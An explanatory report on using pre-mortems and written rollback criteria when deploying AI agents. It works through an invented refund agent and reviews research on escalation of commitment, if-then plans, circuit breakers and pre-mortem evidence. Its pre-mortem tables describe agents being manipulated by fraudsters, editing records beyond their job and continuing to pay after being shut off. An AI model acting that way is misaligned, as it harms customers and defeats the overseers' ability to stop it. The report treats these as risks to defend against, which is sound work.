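# Pre-mortems and precommitted rollback criteria for deploying AI agents

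## What pre-mortems and rollback criteria are

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. A rollback criterion is a condition, written before a product launches, that specifies what observation will lead its owners to withdraw it, who will do so, and by when. Project teams and software engineers used both well before today's AI agents existed. Companies and government agencies now use them, or at least recommend them, for AI systems that act on real accounts and customers. The reasoning is that a team can judge a product's dangers more calmly before it has staked money and reputation on the launch, so it should decide then what would make it stop. It is harder to find out whether teams do stop when their criteria are met.

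### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing files or moving money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines, defines such a system by its capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Some agents propose each step and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously and a person can only override them.

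*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To be included, an agent had to work towards a goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls (requests to another program) by itself, and have permission to change things on a computer. On six of the 30, all platforms for building business agents, a finished agent can start work when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and run without human involvement. Prior approval seems to be the exception in offices too. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals in those fields, and 36% said that people approve most AI actions before they take effect. Another 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions.

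### An invented example: the refund agent

In this made-up example, an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's request, looks up the order, and pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to staff. At full scale it would handle 2,000 requests a day, and the average refund is $60. In testing, 1% of its refunds were wrong, meaning the customer had no right to the money or received the wrong amount. For the first release, the shop gives the agent 5% of requests, or 100 a day, and leaves the rest with staff.

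If every request ended in a refund, that error rate would produce about one wrong payment a day in the first release and 20 a day at full scale, for a daily total of $1,200. The shop may well accept this, since its staff also make mistakes.

Those numbers mean something different once the agent is live, because a wrong refund now pays out real money. Customers now choose the cases instead of the shop, and some will look for a wording that gets them paid. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons why checks before release miss problems: outsiders find misuses that no tester thought of, the system interacts with other systems that were absent from the test, some harms take time to build up, and later updates may escape the checks that the first version went through. The paper is about catastrophic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, but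 none of these reasons depends on scale, so all of them can apply to a refund agent.

### Why withdrawal is a costly decision

Before launch, an organization can drop an agent and lose what it spent on development, but after launch other people have arranged their work around it. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* (2023), guidance from Amazon's cloud business for teams that run software, describes a team whose new release has become unstable while people are using it. The team must either cut users off now or wait, knowing that the fault may hurt them anyway. AWS lists this situation among common bad practices and recommends planning how to reverse a change before releasing it.

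O'Brien and colleagues add that shutting down a large AI model can break the applications that customers have built on it, send those customers to competitors, and in some industries endanger lives. A cautious company may also lose ground to a less cautious one. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is built into many other products.

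The same happens on a smaller scale with the refund agent, which becomes harder to withdraw the better it does. If the shop switches it off during the first release, staff can handle the extra 100 requests without much trouble. Suppose the shop then widens the release and, after six good months, has moved most of its refund staff to other jobs and promised customers their money within minutes. Switching the agent off would now leave too few people to handle 2,000 requests a day.

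Owners have milder options. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, removing features and forbidding risky uses, with full shutdown as the most severe measure. The shop could let the agent keep paying small refunds and send everything above $100 to staff. In a strict rollback, the owners go further and withdraw the released version, returning to an earlier one or to no agent at all. This often fixes the problem with ordinary software, but it does not undo the actions an agent has already taken, so the shop would not get its money back.

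### From imagined failure to written plan

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, distinguishes the pre-mortem from the usual critique, in which the leader asks what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the project has failed and asks what did go wrong, and each person writes down reasons before anyone speaks. At the shop, the resulting list of causes might include customers discovering that "the parcel never came" always gets them paid, the agent paying twice when the payment system is slow to respond, and nobody looking at the results over a holiday weekend.

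The team can remove some of those causes. It can block a second payment on the same order and put somebody on duty for the weekend. The shop can't test how many customers will make false claims about parcels, so somebody has to watch for them once the agent is live. Klein notes in passing that the exercise makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble. A rollback criterion is an instruction to roll back the agent when one such sign appears.

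A complete criterion for the first release of the refund agent could read:

> If the clerk who checks the agent's refunds finds five wrong ones paid on the same day, the customer-service manager on duty shuts off the agent's access to the payment system within 30 minutes of the fifth finding and returns all refund requests to staff.

The trigger is the measurable part. It consists of a signal (wrong refunds that the clerk finds), a threshold (five) and a time window (one day). Five is well above the one a day that testing predicts, though an unlucky day could still cause a false alarm, in which the trigger fires although nothing is wrong. The rest of the sentence states the action, the person responsible and the deadline. By contrast, everybody at the launch meeting could agree to "we will pause the agent if quality becomes unacceptable" without being obliged to do anything.

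The named person is more than a formality. Perez argues that a stop needs a technical means, somebody with the authority to use it, and agreement on what evidence is enough and whose judgment counts. Even that may not be enough if nobody has the job of stopping the system. In February 2026 a man fell and became caught at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. All of them had the authority to press the marked stop button, but none had the job of doing so, and none pressed it. He died ten days later.

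Rollback can also be automatic. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its technical standard for AI in government, recommends automatic return to the last stable version when a pre-defined critical failure occurs, and leaves people to analyse all other failures and decide what to do. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues see a case for automatic restrictions where failure is fast or where a company wants to be sure of keeping to its own limit, and they keep manual restrictions for problems that no threshold covers. A written criterion therefore sets a minimum, and the shop's manager may still switch the agent off for a reason that never came up in the pre-mortem.

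Once a trigger is met, staff follow the response plan, a written list of who does what next, including how to undo the harm and when to restart the agent. At the shop, the manager uses a kill switch, a control the engineers built before release that halts the agent at once without new software. Two clerks take over the queue, and someone in accounts reviews the agent's recent refunds and recovers what she can. Under the plan's restart condition, the agent stays off until the engineers have found the cause and it has handled the failed cases correctly in a new test.

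The three documents depend on each other. A failure that nobody imagined probably has no trigger. If a trigger has no plan behind it, the manager will face a pile of unanswered requests as soon as she acts, which gives her a good reason to delay. Writing the plan can also expose a bad criterion, for example by revealing that the manager on duty has no login for the payment system. For ordinary software, AWS's *OPS07-BP05 Make informed decisions to deploy systems and changes* recommends holding a pre-mortem, developing criteria that would start a rollback, and rehearsing the rollback in a table-top exercise. AWS rates the risk of skipping these steps as "low", which seems too low for an agent that can pay out money.

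### Origins and present use

The pre-mortem comes from Gary Klein's project work. McDermott (2023) recalls a kickoff meeting about twenty years earlier where Klein asked the staff to imagine that the project had failed and explain why. Rollback criteria come from software operations, where the rule in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* is to "roll back first and diagnose afterward" when a release behaves unexpectedly. AI labs' safety policies use a related form, the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky (2024) describes as a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, even if that means delaying deployment.

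Official guidance has begun to apply these practices to agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* of June 2026 calls for automatic rollbacks and minimum technical requirements for kill switches at the design stage. The agency also wants a human to be accountable for what each agent does. Singapore's framework calls for gradual deployment, with alert thresholds and failsafes, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

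Practice is well behind the guidance. In an ISACA poll, only 12% of professionals said their organisation has a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 56% did not know how long a halt would take in a security incident. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products in their index. Four others run on their own and have no documented way to stop them, though some may have an undocumented one, since the researchers read public documents and did not test the products. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

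Perez studied what happens once harm occurs, using reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms. Two AI models from rival laboratories classified the reports, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed beforehand. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. This figure probably understates how quickly owners act, because there is little to record when an owner withdraws a system early enough, and the coding rules do not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 87% came from institutions (companies, agencies, courts, infrastructure providers) and only 32 from a technical cutoff inside the system. This fits the emphasis on named people and written authority, but it does not show that writing criteria helps, because Perez recorded what stopped each system and not whether its owners had decided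 anything in advance.

### Three things "it works" could mean

People who say this kind of preparation works may mean that it helps people foresee more failures, stop sooner, or reduce harm. Evidence for one of these effects is often poor evidence for the others.

Foresight is the easiest to measure. An experimenter can give volunteers a plan, ask half of them to imagine that it has failed, and count the reasons each half gives for failure. But a longer list doesn't always help. If the shop's team names twenty possible causes instead of ten, and the agent then fails in a way that isn't on the list, the exercise improved foresight without helping the shop.

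Earlier stopping means that owners withdraw a failing agent sooner than they would have without the written criterion. This is hard to measure because nobody sees what the same manager would have done without one. Speed alone is also weak evidence that a criterion works, since a threshold of one wrong refund would make the shop stop the agent all the time, mostly for false alarms.

Customers and the shop care about reducing harm, and stopping the agent doesn't always do that. Suppose a fault raises the agent's wrong refunds to ten a day during the first release. Stopping a week sooner prevents 70 of them, or $4,200 at the average refund. But if a group of fraudsters finds the right wording to fool the agent and takes everything it can in one morning, the clerk's check comes too late, and the money is gone even if the manager follows the criterion exactly. Harm can also fall without a stop,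 as when the pre-mortem leads the team to block double payments before launch. A shop that writes rollback criteria probably also tests more thoroughly and watches more closely, so its low losses may owe little to the criteria.

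## Does deciding in advance make people stop in time?

A rollback criterion is a precommitment, a decision made in advance so that it is harder to decide otherwise later. At the invented online shop, the manager on duty must shut off the refund agent after five wrong refunds in a day, whatever she thinks of it by then. This rule is worth having only if she would otherwise decide badly, probably by stopping the agent too late. People usually expect this because of escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Psychologists have studied this tendency for fifty years, and their results are more mixed than one might expect for such a well-known idea.

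### How strongly people hold on to a failing course

The research began with Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance executive of a company with falling earnings. Half chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division would receive $10 million for development. The other half read that somebody else had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results. Some learned that the funded division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest learned the opposite. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

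Students who had picked a division themselves and then saw it fail gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the division that had received the first money got between $8 million and $9.5 million. The first $10 million was gone in every group, so the amount already spent can't explain the difference. Staw attributed this to self-justification, where people responsible for a bad decision keep paying to show that it was a good one.

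Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers and did not find his effect. Participants put more money into divisions that were doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. The sample was 1.5 times the size of Staw's and had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, the study did not ask participants who chose a division to justify their choice in writing, as Staw had. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) describes public justification as a known way to produce strong escalation. Companies often start with a written business case when they deploy an AI agent, so the omitted step may matter most here.

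FORRT's entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this failed replication and one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans before collecting data, reports partial support for Staw.

More evidence exists on the related sunk-cost effect, in which money already spent makes people more willing to continue. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2015) pooled 100 results from earlier research. In the 62 that concerned whether to continue a project, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62). If willingness to continue follows a bell curve, the average person who has already spent money on a project is more willing to continue than about two-thirds of people who have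 not. Individual results varied widely. The effect was larger when more time had passed between the first decision and the later one, so it may be stronger for products that stay in use for years. Familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce it.

Most of those experiments used imaginary money, which may matter a great deal. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) found the usual sunk cost effect when people answered hypothetical questions, but it reversed when the payoffs were real, and people who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) still call the effect "empirically elusive". But Roth and colleagues found larger effects in surveys and field studies than in imagined scenarios, so imaginary money can't be the whole explanation.

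Real companies show some of the same behaviour. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes Guenzel's research on takeovers. In some deals the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares, so a rise in its share price before completion makes the purchase more expensive without improving the acquired business. Guenzel found that sunk costs of this kind cut by 8% to 9% the rate at which buyers later sold the business. There was no such effect in deals that fixed the price in dollars. This is a fairly clean test, and it found a modest effect.

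Responsibility also seems to change how people read evidence. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues (2012), participants who had started a project judged the information they had gathered with a bias towards reinvesting, which accounted for part of their escalation. At the shop, the product manager who argued for the agent could dismiss five wrong refunds as the result of unusual customers. He may also be thinking of his colleagues, since a product launch usually has an audience. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, found in three preregistered studies that people persist largely to protect their reputation and relationships, and that escalation fades without an audience.

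### Targets, budgets and if-then plans

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to bad news about a losing project. One of the most effective was to set a minimum target in advance, along with a change of policy to follow if the project missed it, which is very close to a rollback criterion. Making a bad outcome less threatening also worked well, as did judging people by how they made the decision instead of by its outcome. A company could combine all three, since a manager who won't lose her bonus for withdrawing an agent has less reason to argue with the target.

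Budgets set a similar limit, and they can make people stop too early. Chip Heath (1995) argued that people set a mental budget for a project and quit once they exceed it, even when the next dollar would be well spent. He argued that they escalate mainly when they have no budget or can't track their spending. A loss limit for the refund agent would have the same fault. If the shop capped total wrong refunds at $5,000, it would stop the agent at that sum whether the losses took a week or two years to build up.

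The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues distinguish a goal ("I intend to reach Z") from an implementation intention, or if-then plan ("If situation X arises, I will do Y"). In their theory, the plan links the situation to the response in the person's mind, so that she responds when the situation arises without deliberating again.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether such plans help people quit. At the University of Hamburg, 183 participants took what they believed was a general-knowledge test. Beforehand, each chose one of three strategies, which differed in how many questions appeared on a screen, and justified the choice in writing. One group then went straight to the test. A second group first repeated to themselves the goal of working only with the best strategy. Two more groups did the same and also planned how to respond to disappointing feedback. One of these planned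 to switch strategy, and the other planned to think about how things had been going.

The computer gave participants false scores for two sets of ten screens. The first score was mediocre, and the second was either much higher or much lower. Participants could then switch strategy or carry on.

| Preparation | Switched after a decline | Switched after an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
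| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal and plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal and plan to think | 70% | 35% |

The goal alone had almost no effect on whether people switched, which gives some reason to distrust goals like "We will pause the agent if quality becomes unacceptable." The plan to switch raised the odds of switching to about two and a half times those of the unprepared group. But people with that plan ignored their recent improvement and acted on an outdated report, while those who had planned to think took the improvement into account.

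Each figure in the table comes from only 22 to 24 people, and the evidence that the thinking plan's effect depended on recent results was borderline in the main analysis (p = 0.07). More than four in ten of those who planned to switch still didn't. The strategies had no effect on anyone's score, so nobody gained by changing. The experiment shows that a specific plan can make people stop more often, but not whether stopping leaves them better off.

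A second experiment added time pressure. Forty-eight participants in New York imagined commuting to a new job, chose a way to travel, and then heard from their boss that they were late too often. Each had a plan either to switch or to think, and half had only 5.5 seconds to say how likely they were to keep travelling the same way. Without the time limit, both groups leaned slightly towards changing, averaging about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. With it, the average rose to 6.7 among those who had planned to switch and was 4.1 among those who had planned to think. The exact numbers deserve little weight because each group had twelve people and the commute was imaginary, but it is plausible that a simple instruction works better under time pressure than a plan to reflect.

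Some further evidence for planning to reflect comes from three experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), one with a standard escalation task and two based on poker. Having participants plan to deliberate at a critical moment made them less likely to stick with a failing course. So a team that can't agree on a threshold for withdrawal could still benefit from deciding in advance what will trigger a meeting to reconsider.

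### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

People can ignore a plan that exists only in their heads. Stock exchanges prevent this with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall by a preset amount. US exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Falls of 7% triggered halts on four days in March 2020, and the exchanges kept the system.

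China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it reached both within half an hour of opening, hitting the second after only a couple of minutes of trading following the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

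One reason it gave was the magnet effect, in which people rush to act before a trigger fires and so help to set it off. Suppose a trader wants to sell some time this week and sees that the index is down 4%. If it falls another 1%, trading will halt for a while, perhaps for the rest of the day. She sells at once, other traders do the same for the same reason, and their sales push the index to the threshold. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) describes this mechanism in a theoretical model, in which the prospect of a halt can make prices less stable.

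Tests with market data disagree about how often this happens. Cho and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared the day's upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect on the Spanish exchange. A share that reaches its limit there goes into a short auction instead of a halt, so traders have less reason to fear missing their chance to trade. Both studies cover limits on single shares, which provide many cases to study. Market-wide halts are much rarer, and it is hard to tell whether traders in China sold because a halt was approaching or would have sold anyway.

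A magnet effect requires people who can see the trigger coming and gain by acting before it. Most of the refund agent's customers don't know about its rollback criterion, but fraudsters who learned of it would have good reason to file all their claims in one morning, before the clerk found a fifth wrong refund. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping the threshold confidential and capping the agent's hourly payouts. Inside the company, the criterion may instead delay the rollback, because a clerk who has found four wrong refunds may search less carefully for a fifth if her boss likes the agent.

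### A fixed rule or judgement on the day

Economists have a similar dispute, mostly about how governments should manage the economy. Kydland and Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a government with excellent judgement can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, because people anticipate its choices. In their example, a government says it will not protect houses built on a flood plain, but people build there anyway because they expect it to build dams once there are enough houses. If the government could bind itself, people would not build there and the dams would be unnecessary.

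This argument for binding rules holds even if the shop's managers are perfectly rational. If the shop's engineers expect the agent to stay on however badly it performs, they have less reason to fix it quickly, and the company that supplied the agent has less reason to help.

The main objection is that people write the rule when they know least. Before launch, the shop has only test results to go on. Its threshold of five wrong refunds a day suits the first release, but at full scale the shop expects 20 wrong refunds a day. If nobody changed the criterion, the manager would have to shut down the agent every day even though it was working as planned. A manager who was free to use her judgement would see immediately that this made no sense. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester treat abandoning a promising project too early as a mistake, as well as persisting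 with a failing one. If the reversed effect that Negrini and colleagues found with real money is common, some managers already tend to quit too soon, and a strict rule would make that worse.

The shop can partly address this by changing the rule before the trigger fires. Raising the threshold on the day the release widens, using the new request numbers, is ordinary maintenance, but the criterion is meant to prevent the shop from raising it on the afternoon of the fifth wrong refund. If the manager helped to launch the agent, her judgement that afternoon isn't neutral, given what Schultze and colleagues found about how people in that position weigh evidence.

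The harm from each mistake also matters. If a hopeful manager lets a fault that causes ten wrong refunds a day run for an extra week, the shop loses $4,200. If a false alarm during the first release costs $400 in staff overtime, that delay costs as much as about ten false alarms, and a fairly crude rule is good enough. After the shop has moved its refund staff to other jobs, a false alarm leaves 2,000 customers a day waiting. A crude rule then does much more damage, and it makes more sense for the criterion to require a smaller step, such as sending the larger refunds to staff.

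The shop can also restart a stopped agent, which makes this choice easier than the one Staw's students faced. The manager can follow a fixed rule for stopping the agent, when she is in a hurry, and use her judgement about restarting it, when she has time to read the cases. Google similarly advises rolling back first and diagnosing afterwards. This approach also fits the second experiment by Henderson and colleagues, in which time pressure strengthened the plan to switch but not the plan to think.

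### From students and traders to companies

Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students who were used to making economic decisions. They warn that research on students may overstate how much managers persist with a failing course of action. If managers persist less than those studies suggest, rollback criteria would have less to correct.

The Hamburg experiment also made stopping unusually easy. The same person made the plan and carried it out soon afterwards. The bad news appeared on a screen where she couldn't miss it, and switching took one click. In a company, the criterion may be a year old by the time it matters. Its author may have left, somebody has to notice that the trigger has been met, and the person who acts on it will upset customers and colleagues. I expect a plan to be somewhat less effective under those conditions, though a company also has help the students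 lacked, such as a written document and colleagues who can point to it.

Market circuit breakers are most comparable to rollbacks that software performs automatically, because nobody on the trading floor has to agree to the halt. They are weak evidence of whether a manager will follow a written instruction. China's experience is relevant to the manager's superiors, because the regulator followed its circuit-breaker rule twice and then withdrew it.

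Evidence from working organisations is more limited. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested two standard recommendations in a working organisation. They found conditional support for giving the later decision to somebody who did not make the first one, but reducing the risk of project failure did not reduce escalation. For the refund agent, this favours letting the customer-service manager decide whether to shut it off, rather than the product manager who argued for the launch, provided that she can do so without asking him.

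## How to run a pre-mortem, and what it has been shown to do

A pre-mortem is a quick way to list the failures that the shop's rollback criteria should cover. Its supporters include management consultants and the contractors who run American nuclear sites, several of whom repeat the same wrong figure for how well it works. The better evidence shows that people who do one usually name more problems and lose some confidence in their plan. In one small experiment, they also made fewer mistakes afterwards.

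### Klein's procedure

Klein thinks teams need the exercise because people keep their doubts to themselves. McDermott watched him demonstrate this in a 2022 class. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, many people raised their hands.

A pre-mortem has five steps:

1. The project manager briefs everyone on the plan.
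2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason for the failure.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and the leader writes it where everyone can see it. They keep going round until the lists run out.
5. The project manager goes through the combined list and changes the plan.

For step 2, the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on a 2003 book by Klein, suggests that the leader pretend to look into a crystal ball that shows a total, embarrassing disaster but not its cause. Klein argues that people who look for flaws in the ordinary way miss some because they still assume the plan will work.

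Step 3 is silent because in an open discussion the loudest people choose the direction and the others follow. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide from companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy, allows up to 20 minutes for this step. The leader moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. McDermott allows two minutes but asks for specific reasons, so "budget" or "management" is too vague.

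Klein describes a pre-mortem on software for military air-campaign planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team used it.

EFCOG recommends inviting someone from each part of the project, plus a "wild card" from outside the project who has broad experience. Koller and Lovallo, who write about corporate decisions, advise against letting the chief executive or the project's champion run the meeting. At the shop, the product manager who argued for the agent should attend, but someone else should lead.

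The meeting can take less than 30 minutes with McDermott's method and about an hour with the Weather Service's. EFCOG's version averages three hours because the team also plans a response to every risk. The Weather Service's teams deal with the two or three worst problems first, meet again about the rest, and reread the list every three or four months. An agent can change faster than that, so its owners should probably also reread the list whenever they widen the release or the supplier updates the underlying model.

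EFCOG advises holding the meeting early, since naming a risk later can sound like criticism of a colleague's work. But the team must know enough about the plan to find fault with it. For the refund agent, a good time is after the engineers have decided which tools it will have and before anyone has promised a launch date.

### Prompts for an AI agent

A general announcement of failure lets people choose what kind of failure to imagine. With an AI agent, they will probably think first of wrong answers, because the tests checked for those. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar gap in AI labs' safety frameworks. Many of them concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and are less systematic about what it has access to and where people use it.

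The leader can correct for this by announcing several failures, one at a time, and giving people two or three minutes to explain each. These would suit an agent that handles money:

| Kind of failure | What the leader announces |
|---|---|
| Wrong action | The agent paid hundreds of customers who had no right to the money. |
| Misuse | Strangers worked out how to get money from the agent. |
| Excess permissions | The agent changed records that had nothing to do with its job. |
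| Silent decline | The agent got worse for three months before anybody noticed. |
| Dependence | We switched the agent off, and another part of the business stopped working. |
| Failed stop | The manager switched the agent off, and it kept paying. |

For wrong actions, it helps to compare the agent's accuracy with the accuracy the task requires. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied 774 AI cases and built a method around this gap. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for $60 refunds but not for $6,000 refunds.

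Permissions need their own question in the pre-mortem because engineers often find it easiest to give an agent a staff member's login. An agent with a clerk's login may edit customer accounts in cases where the clerk would know not to.

People are unlikely to imagine a silent decline unless the leader asks about it, because it has no obvious starting point. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a webinar about running agents, includes drift among the problems. Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives or in how it represents that data, and it can lead to serious errors without a crash.

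In the last two announcements, withdrawing the agent causes the failure. A team building a product rarely thinks about removing it, so an ordinary pre-mortem could easily miss these failures.

The leader can also bring reports of what went wrong elsewhere. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that ranks past AI incidents by how closely they match a planned product, including its technical features and users. An earlier tool, Farsight, finds incident reports that resemble the instructions a developer has written for an AI system. It is probably best to hand out these reports after the silent writing, because people who have just read about one failure may have trouble thinking of a different kind.

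### The refund agent's five failures

Seven people attend the shop's pre-mortem: the product manager, two engineers, the customer-service manager, the clerk who checks refunds, someone from accounts, and a warehouse supervisor as the wild card. A colleague from marketing leads it because she has no stake in the agent. The seven write for three minutes on each of the six announcements and produce 23 different reasons. They shorten the list using a method from EFCOG's guide, in which each person puts three stickers on the risks that worry them most. Six failures get nearly all the votes.

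The warehouse supervisor supplied one of the six. The stock software holds every returned item until somebody closes the refund case, so if the agent stops, returned goods will pile up in the warehouse. Nobody else at the meeting knew this. An engineer can fix it before launch by letting staff release items by hand, so this failure doesn't need a rollback criterion.

The team ranks the other five failures using a standard engineering method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI systems. For each failure, the team considers how severe it would be, how likely it is, and how hard it would be to detect. The shop does this in dollars by estimating the chance of each failure during a three-month first release, the loss per day, and the number of days before anybody would notice, then multiplying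 the three.

| Rank | Failure | Chance | Loss per day | Days unnoticed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager shuts off the agent, but payments it has already queued still go out | 20% | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Not estimated |
| 2 | After an update by the supplier, the agent refuses customers who have a right to a refund | 30% | $400 | 30 | $3,600 |
| 3 | Fraudsters share a wording that gets false claims about missing parcels paid | 40% | $1,200 | 5 | $2,400 |
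| 4 | Impostors persuade the agent to change the card on other people's orders and collect their refunds | 10% | $600 | 15 | $900 |
| 5 | The agent refunds a whole order when the customer returned one item | 50% | $300 | 1 | $150 |

The failed stop comes first even though it has no figure. It costs nothing until something else goes wrong, but then the shop keeps losing money after the manager has done everything the criterion requires.

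The wrong refusals rank second because the clerk checks only the refunds that the agent has paid. The shop would learn about these mistakes from complaints and disputed card payments, perhaps a month later. The team assumes ten wrong refusals a day, at $40 each in fees and lost business.

False claims about parcels look like true ones until the courier's delivery records arrive, which takes five days. Stolen refunds are even harder to spot, because the clerk sees the right order and the right amount. The engineers considered preventing this by removing the agent's permission to edit orders, but the agent needs that permission to mark an order as refunded. The engineers can narrow the permission, but the shop still needs to watch for changes to card details.

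The sample criterion from earlier in this report, five wrong refunds in a day, would catch the last failure on the day it began. It would catch the false parcel claims five days late and might never catch the wrong refusals. The failure it handles best is therefore the cheapest of the five. The criterion seemed natural because the tests measured wrong payments.

All these numbers are guesses, and the ranking depends on them. If the chance of fraud is 70% instead of 40%, the expected loss from fraud rises to $4,200 and fraud ranks above the wrong refusals. The ranking is good enough to decide which criterion to write first, but not to set a budget for losses.

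### The 30% claim

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. This is the one experiment Klein cites in his 2007 article, where he writes that imagining an event has already happened improves the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." Collins points out this error in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence.

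Others have repeated Klein's version. EFCOG's guide gives the figure as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how clinics could help patients stop smoking, describes it as a 30% gain in accuracy. A company that relied on this would expect its pre-mortem to predict failures better than the experiment justifies.

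Whether a pre-mortem produces even a greater number of reasons depends on the method it is compared with. In a master's thesis from Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by thinking about the worst case, and the number of reasons did not differ significantly. In another experiment in the thesis, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The two methods also led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with enough time could use both.

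### Confidence, quality and results

Most of the later experiments measured confidence. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared five conditions among 178 university students, who were given a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. By Collins's account, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students had thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

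Neither change was clearly an improvement. Losing confidence helps only if people were overconfident, and the experiment did not test whether the plan would have worked. The recovery could even be dangerous, because a team might leave the meeting reassured by remedies it has only written down.

Smaller studies broadly support the drop in confidence. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Those who imagined that it had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, so one person can probably get some of the benefit alone. But Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to replicate an older finding that students become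 less overconfident about an exam when they list reasons they might do badly. That exercise resembles a pre-mortem, except that students treat failure as possible instead of imagining that it has already happened.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the largest set of studies, with 2,345 participants across three preregistered studies and a pilot. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it did not make them more likely to act to improve their results, such as by doing more research or changing a prediction. Participants worked alone on personal goals, so a team with a manager and a deadline may behave differently.

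*How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) reports an experiment, first published as a journal article in 2016, that tested the quality of the risks people identify. The 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both.

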